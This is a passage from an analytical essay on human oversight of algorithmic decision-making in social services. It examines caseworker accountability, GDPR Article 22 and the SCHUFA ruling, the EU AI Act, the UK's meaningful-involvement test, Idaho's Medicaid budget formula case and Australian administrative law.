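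The evidence from child protection is the best reply to Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. Allegheny County's call screeners often noticed scores that were too low, and the Colorado teams whom Grimon and Mills studied probably prevented some harm by using a score without following it mechanically. These workers had information about the particular families they were judging that the tool lacked. Green's claim is therefore too strong, but Green is right that a policy should not assume people can oversee algorithms in every job.

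His claim that oversight policies legitimise flawed tools is harder to test, since nobody can observe which tools agencies would have adopted under other policies. But officials do sometimes argue as he describes. New York City's child protection agency and HMRC both defended their systems by pointing out that people, not software, made the final decisions.

But governments also adopt flawed tools without promising that anyone will correct the results, as Australia did with Robodebt and its home care formula. Removing human oversight from the policies would not by itself have made either scheme more acceptable or less likely.

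A better response is to let agencies keep human overrides but stop them from using those overrides to defend a bad tool. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, proposes testing whether human oversight works and not relying on it where it fails. The EDPS recommends treating a system as automated by default if staff rely heavily on its advice, even if a person makes the final decision. It also says that a system should not be in use if people have to intervene frequently to prevent harm.

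Green's institutional review could usefully add to overrides but not replace them. A public hearing in Arkansas would probably not have found that a vendor had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, but a nurse could see that a particular patient's hours made no sense. Agencies would also struggle to supply the evidence he wants. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial tasks. The Colorado trial is unusual because it measured what happened to the people concerned.

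### Who is responsible for the decision

English professional standards hold social workers responsible for their decisions, whether or not they use a tool. Social Work England's *Social Work Week 2026* (2026) lists the regulator's six standards, the third of which requires social workers to be accountable for the quality of their practice and their decisions. In London, Islington Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* tells staff that this standard applies when they use AI. The council adds that there is no statutory guidance on AI in adult social care.

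The British Association of Social Workers (BASW) takes a similar position. In its *Generative AI and Social Work Practice Guidance* (2025), BASW tells social workers to check AI-generated text carefully and use their professional judgement. According to Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*, BASW also called on employers to provide clear guidance and training. An opinion article in BASW's magazine discusses whether the app's makers, the employer or whoever supplied the information is to blame when a risk assessment goes badly wrong. The writer concludes that the social worker is ultimately accountable for decisions based on the assessment.

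Holding a professional responsible for a machine output is reasonable when she can edit a draft and has time to check it. It makes much less sense when she cannot change the output. *Don't blame me* (2026) explains that moral responsibility usually requires that a person's actions caused the outcome and that she understood the situation well enough. In its experiment on overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had done less to cause a crash than participants with a meaningful choice. The participants were not social workers, but the result suggests that making someone formally responsible for a decision she cannot change will not make her feel responsible for it.

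An Australian home care assessor can fairly be held responsible for entering accurate answers and for reporting a result that looks wrong. If the answers are correct but the formula gives the wrong class, the officials who designed and approved the formula should be responsible. The EDPS checklist supports this kind of division by recommending that agencies look for the root cause of a failure instead of a scapegoat.

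Social Work England's *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice* summarises a discussion in which some social workers said that AI should play no role in deciding about someone's care, and that regulation should make this explicit. A rule that applied this view literally would also forbid a risk score that a social worker was free to ignore, even if it helped her notice a child in danger.

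In its sixth standard, the regulator already asks social workers to challenge practices, systems and processes where necessary. This gives them a professional reason to object to a bad tool, but it does not oblige the agency to change the tool. Employers could make such objections more useful by letting staff record what they would have decided whenever they disagree with a binding output. The record would protect a social worker who had warned of a mistake, and auditors could use it to find errors that the agency would otherwise file as routine decisions.

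## What the law requires of human involvement

A regulator can hold a social worker responsible for a decision, but the social worker can change it only if the law and her agency give her that power. Few laws address this power directly. Legal rules mostly cover whether a person made the decision and what the service user can demand if nobody did.

### Solely automated decisions in the European Union

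The European Union's main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated processing.

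Stopping or refusing a benefit clearly has legal effects, so disputes in social services usually concern the word "solely". An agency could try to avoid the rule by having a clerk click "approve" on every case. The EU's data protection authorities rejected this in their 2017 guidelines, which, as quoted by Rijo, require that human involvement be "not a token review". According to SocialMag, the French Défenseur des droits, a public body that handles complaints about public services, similarly wants human control to be concrete and significant.

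Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards. Welfare agencies mostly need the authorising law, because their clients have no ordinary contract with them and people who need the money for rent are hardly free to refuse consent. For decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, an agency can rely only on explicit consent or on a law that serves a substantial public interest. This stricter rule affects almost every decision about home care or disability benefits.

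### When a score is already the decision

The most important judgment for risk scores concerned a woman, known in the case as OQ, who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked about the data behind her score, SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the decisions.

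In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that when SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produces a score, that is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if another organisation "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally lacks the information. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

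The SCHUFA test could also apply to a benefit office. Suppose a national agency calculates fraud scores, and a municipal office stops payments to nearly everyone with a high score. An officer signs each letter. Even so, the national agency has probably made an automated decision by producing the score, and it needs a law that authorises this.

If the same office calculates the score and stops the payment, a court would look at what the officer did. If she follows the score almost every time and has no opportunity to examine the file, Article 22 of the GDPR probably still applies, even though she signed the decision.

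The CJEU did not say what percentage counts as drawing strongly on a score. The overall rate at which an office follows its scores can be misleading, because in the SCHUFA case the court considered what happened to people with bad scores. For example, an office might receive scores for 1,000 people, of whom 100 are high-risk, then pay all 900 low-risk people and stop payments to 60 of the others. It would have followed the score in 96 per cent of cases, but 40 per cent of the people with high-risk scores would have kept their payments. If it had stopped payments to 97 of the 100, its practice would be much closer to that of the banks in the SCHUFA case.

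Polish job centres, which left about 99 per cent of profiles unchanged, would have struggled to pass this test if Poland had not already abolished profiling. But a court would also consider how long an officer spent on each file, what information she saw and whether she could reach a different result.

The judgment also limits what parliaments can authorise. Article 22 spells out the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision only for automated decisions based on a contract or consent. The CJEU requires laws that authorise automated decisions to provide at least the same rights, along with measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. A parliament therefore cannot let a program stop benefits without giving the people affected a right to human intervention.

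### What an agency must explain

People subject to an automated decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained this phrase in 2025, in case C-203/22, after an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may help, but disclosing the algorithm alone is not enough.

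If a program wrongly counted a loan from a woman's sister as income, a useful explanation would identify the deposit and make clear that she would have qualified without it. A page of equations would not help her correct the mistake. Researchers testing the whole system may need the equations, but the judgment concerns what the individual can demand.

An agency also cannot refuse to explain a decision merely because its supplier claims a trade secret. It must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. Once a court enforces the right to an explanation, the person can get one quickly. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

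The GDPR guarantees an explanation of how a risk score influenced a decision only if Article 22 covers that decision. If a caseworker genuinely considered the score and then made her own decision, the family may have to rely on national administrative law to get that explanation.

### The AI Act and its delayed duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers some of these advisory tools because it is not limited to solely automated decisions. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A system that recommends stopping a disability benefit can therefore be high-risk even if a caseworker makes the decision. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people.

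Child protection scores are harder to classify because the list does not mention child protection, and deciding to investigate a family differs from assessing its eligibility for a service. A tool that helps decide whether parents get family support would fit the wording better than one that helps a call screener decide whether to send an investigator, even though the investigator's visit may frighten the family far more.

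Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output. But oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, and the article does not require a person to decide every case. An agency might therefore argue that it is enough for a team to monitor the system as a whole.

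Organisations that use a system, which the Act calls "deployers", must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs and tell people that they are subject to it. Public bodies must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Under Article 86, a person harmed by a significant decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

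Agencies do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. These were due to start in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list. People may have trouble relying on Article 86 before then because it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, even though it is in a different part of the Act from the postponed duties. Older tools may get longer, since the Act as adopted gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

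Many programs that decide benefits will not fall under the Act. It covers systems that infer how to produce their output, and one of its recitals excludes software that only carries out rules defined by people. Trelleborg's social assistance robot would probably be excluded. So would Robodebt if a European country introduced it, because dividing a year's income by 26 involves no inference. It is less clear whether the Act would cover a formula like Australia's home care algorithm, which takes some of its weights from past cases.

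This is a serious limit, since rule-based programs have caused some of the greatest harm in social services. Article 22 of the GDPR partly makes up for it, because "automated processing" covers simple arithmetic as well as machine learning.

### Britain's new test

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. Article 22 banned significant automated decisions unless an exception applied. The new articles generally allow them, but the agency must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

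Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. An agency can use such data in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The change should therefore affect disability benefits and care packages less than payments that depend only on income.

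The Act defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. The Act's rule for the intelligence services does not require human involvement to be meaningful. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An override button that nobody ever pressed might provide that opportunity, but it would be poor evidence of meaningful involvement in a benefit office.

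The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives more detail in its March 2026 draft on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It says a person should review the decision while she can still affect it, understand the system's limits, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to reach a different result. She has to do this in every case, so spot checks are not enough. Entering the data does not count as meaningful involvement. An assessor who interviewed an older person but had to accept whatever budget the program calculated would not be meaningfully involved in setting it.

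The regulator says in *Meaningful human involvement* that, under the old law too, its guidance did not count rubber-stamping a decision as human involvement. The Act therefore made it easier to permit automated decisions, but no easier for an agency to claim that a person made them.

HMRC's child benefit suspensions show how the draft test might work. HMRC did not regard them as automated because staff made each one by hand. If it did the same now, the regulator would have to ask whether those staff had considered the relevant information and could have reached a different result, and the lack of an employment check would count against HMRC.

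HMRC might also argue that its computers had made no decision. According to the draft, a program that merely applies a simple rule set by a human, such as a shop's rule to accept only certain payment cards, may not be making its own decision, but a program that uses profiling to assess benefit entitlement is. A program that stops a benefit when recorded income passes a limit falls between the two.

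An agency that replaced caseworkers' judgement with a fixed rule could use this as a loophole, claiming that the people who wrote the rule had already decided every case. Elsewhere the draft says that designing a system does not count as meaningful human involvement, because it happens long before anyone considers a particular person. The final guidance should apply the same reasoning to rules that decide who gets a benefit, since a claimant has far more at stake than a shopper with the wrong card.

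The consultation on that guidance closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* expected a final version in the summer. But in November the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still called the guidance forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

Ministers can also change the test by regulation if both houses of Parliament approve. They may declare that a certain type of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. A government could use this power to decide whether quick approvals are sufficient.

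The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, advises that human review should be timely, meaningful and competent. It adds that other laws often require review and transparency even when a decision is not solely automated, so a council that shows a person was involved may still have to meet those requirements.

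### The budget formula in Idaho

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR. People who lose a public benefit can instead rely on the constitutional rule that a state may not take someone's property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this rule to welfare and required states to hold a hearing before ending a recipient's benefits.

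*K.W. v. Armstrong* applied due process to a formula. Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities an individual budget under Medicaid, so that they can live in the community instead of an institution. An assessor interviewed each person and recorded their needs, and the state entered the answers into a spreadsheet known as the budget tool. In simplified form, it calculated:

budget = a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

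Each x is an answer about the person's needs, each weight w is the amount of money attached to that answer, and a is a fixed starting amount. The state derived the weights from past records by regression.

Some people's budgets fell sharply in 2011, and they could not find out why. The state at first treated the formula as a trade secret. Recipients sued in 2012 with help from the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, and the case grew into a class action for about 4,000 people.

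Once the recipients' experts could examine the formula, they found serious faults in its data. Richard Eppink, one of the recipients' lawyers, said that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records because of errors and gaps and built the formula from the rest. This could skew the budgets if the discarded records differed from those the state kept. If people with complicated needs had the messiest files, for example, the formula would have been based mostly on simpler cases and could have set those people's budgets too low.

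In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped Idaho from cutting recipients' budgets without adequate notice. A recipient whose letter gives only the new amount cannot tell whether the assessor misunderstood him, the state changed the weights used to calculate the budget, or his needs appeared to have fallen. He would need different evidence to challenge each.

The trial judge, Lynn Winmill, ruled in March 2016 that the tool was too unreliable to satisfy due process because it produced arbitrary results. He ordered the state to correct it and test it regularly. He also required better notices and a fairer appeal process, so that people could see how their budgets were set and what standards they had to meet to get more. In a settlement approved in 2017, Idaho agreed to develop a new method.

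Winmill's ruling protected people from arbitrary results more than it protected professional judgement. He did not order the state to let caseworkers set the budgets, and a formula built from sound data, with clear notices and a workable appeal, could have met his requirements even if no assessor could override it. The ruling went further than the orders in Arkansas because Winmill also examined whether the formula worked. The Arkansas orders mainly concerned how that state had introduced and explained its algorithm. Other federal courts do not have to follow Winmill's ruling because he is a trial judge.

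### Discretion and automation in Australia

Australian courts start with the power parliament has given an official. If a statute says she "may" stop a payment, she has to consider the particular case. Under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, a court can set aside a decision if an official applied a policy without regard to the merits of the case, or used her own discretion at someone else's direction. An official who accepted every recommendation from a program without considering it would risk breaking these rules.

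A court may find that nobody made a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a man received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum by a certain date. He paid, but the tax office later demanded the interest. Two of the three judges sided with the tax office because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive it. The man therefore could not rely on the letter, even though requiring a mental process usually protects people from thoughtless officials.

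Legislation can override the general rule, as the Aged Care Rules do for home care budgets. An agency can therefore lawfully remove professional judgement if it first gets the rule changed.

After the Robodebt Royal Commission called on the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, the Attorney-General's Department consulted on one from November 2024 to January 2025, but it remains a plan. From 10 December 2026, a narrower reform of privacy law will require agencies and companies covered by the Privacy Act to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make, or substantially help to make, with personal information. These disclosures will help journalists and researchers find such systems, but they will not explain why a particular person's payment stopped or give that person a way to speak to someone who can restore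 it.

### Signatures, reasons and rights

The table compares the rules as they affect a typical decision to refuse or cut a service.

| | Is a nominal signature enough? | Must the agency give reasons? | Who gains a right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | No | It must explain the logic of solely automated decisions | The service user |
| EU: AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 | No, overseers need real authority, though not over every case | It must explain the system's role in certain harmful decisions on request | The service user |
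| United Kingdom | No, but ministers can refine the test | It must give information about solely automated decisions | The service user |
| United States | No general rule | It must give adequate notice when it cuts a protected benefit | The service user |
| Australia | No, if the law gives an official discretion | Often, if the person asks for a statement of reasons | The service user |

A service user may find it hard to prove that an official signed a decision without really making it. She sees a letter with the official's name on it, while the agency holds the logs that show how long the official had the file open. If the agency says that a person decided, it may also refuse the explanation that would help her show otherwise. Judges and regulators who can demand the logs are therefore much better placed to test the agency's claim.

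None of these laws gives caseworkers a general right to override a tool. The AI Act comes closest, because it will require agencies to give overseers enough authority to do their work, but that duty falls on the employer and gives the caseworker no personal right to decide. Under British law, a caseworker's authority is evidence of whether a decision is automated. If she has none, the agency can admit that the decision is automated and provide the safeguards for automated decisions instead of giving her authority.

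Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from some automated decisions, and it can protect caseworkers' discretion only indirectly. If a service user challenged a benefit office's automated decisions and a court found that they had no legal basis, the office might make officers' involvement meaningful by letting them depart from the score. But it could also ask parliament for a law authorising the automation.

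### Why a later review is not the same

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement in making a decision from human intervention, which a person can request after an automated decision. Both should involve someone with real influence over the result. Intervention can protect only people who ask for it, while a caseworker who considers every case can also protect those who do not know that the program is wrong.

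Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 of them wrong. If a tenth of the people with wrong decisions ask for a review, and reviewers correct 80 per cent of the errors in those cases, 40 people get the right result. A caseworker who checked every case first and caught 30 per cent of the errors would protect 150 people. For reviews to correct as many errors, 37.5 per cent of the people with wrong decisions would have to request one. People with dementia, little education or no settled address may be especially unlikely to do so.

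A review starts after the decision, often with less information than a caseworker could have gathered beforehand. A caseworker can telephone before a payment stops and learn that a woman missed her appointment because she was in hospital. A reviewer may have only the program's record of an absence and whatever the woman can send, and by then she may have missed the rent. If the law allows reviewers only to check the inputs and repeat the calculation, they cannot exercise the judgement that the program left out.

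Defenders of later review can reasonably reply that spending ten minutes on each of the 10,000 cases would take almost 1,700 hours, and the 9,500 people with correct decisions might have to wait for their money. Staff who approve file after file may also soon stop checking them properly. If 200 people requested reviews, at two hours each, these would take only 400 hours, and reviewers could concentrate on cases in which someone had said what was wrong.

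In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability insurance payments before a full hearing. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, the likely value of more safeguards and the cost to the government. It ruled this way partly because eligibility depended largely on medical reports and the payments were not based on financial need. The Court distinguished the welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), who could be left with nothing to live on while they waited for a hearing.

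Matching the timing of human review to the type of decision is more useful than requiring a person to decide first in every case. A later review is usually enough for a routine increase in child benefit, but a professional should consider the case before an agency stops a frail man's care. An agency can keep paying cash benefits until it completes a review, but people who never ask for a review will still lose their money unless the agency also checks their cases.
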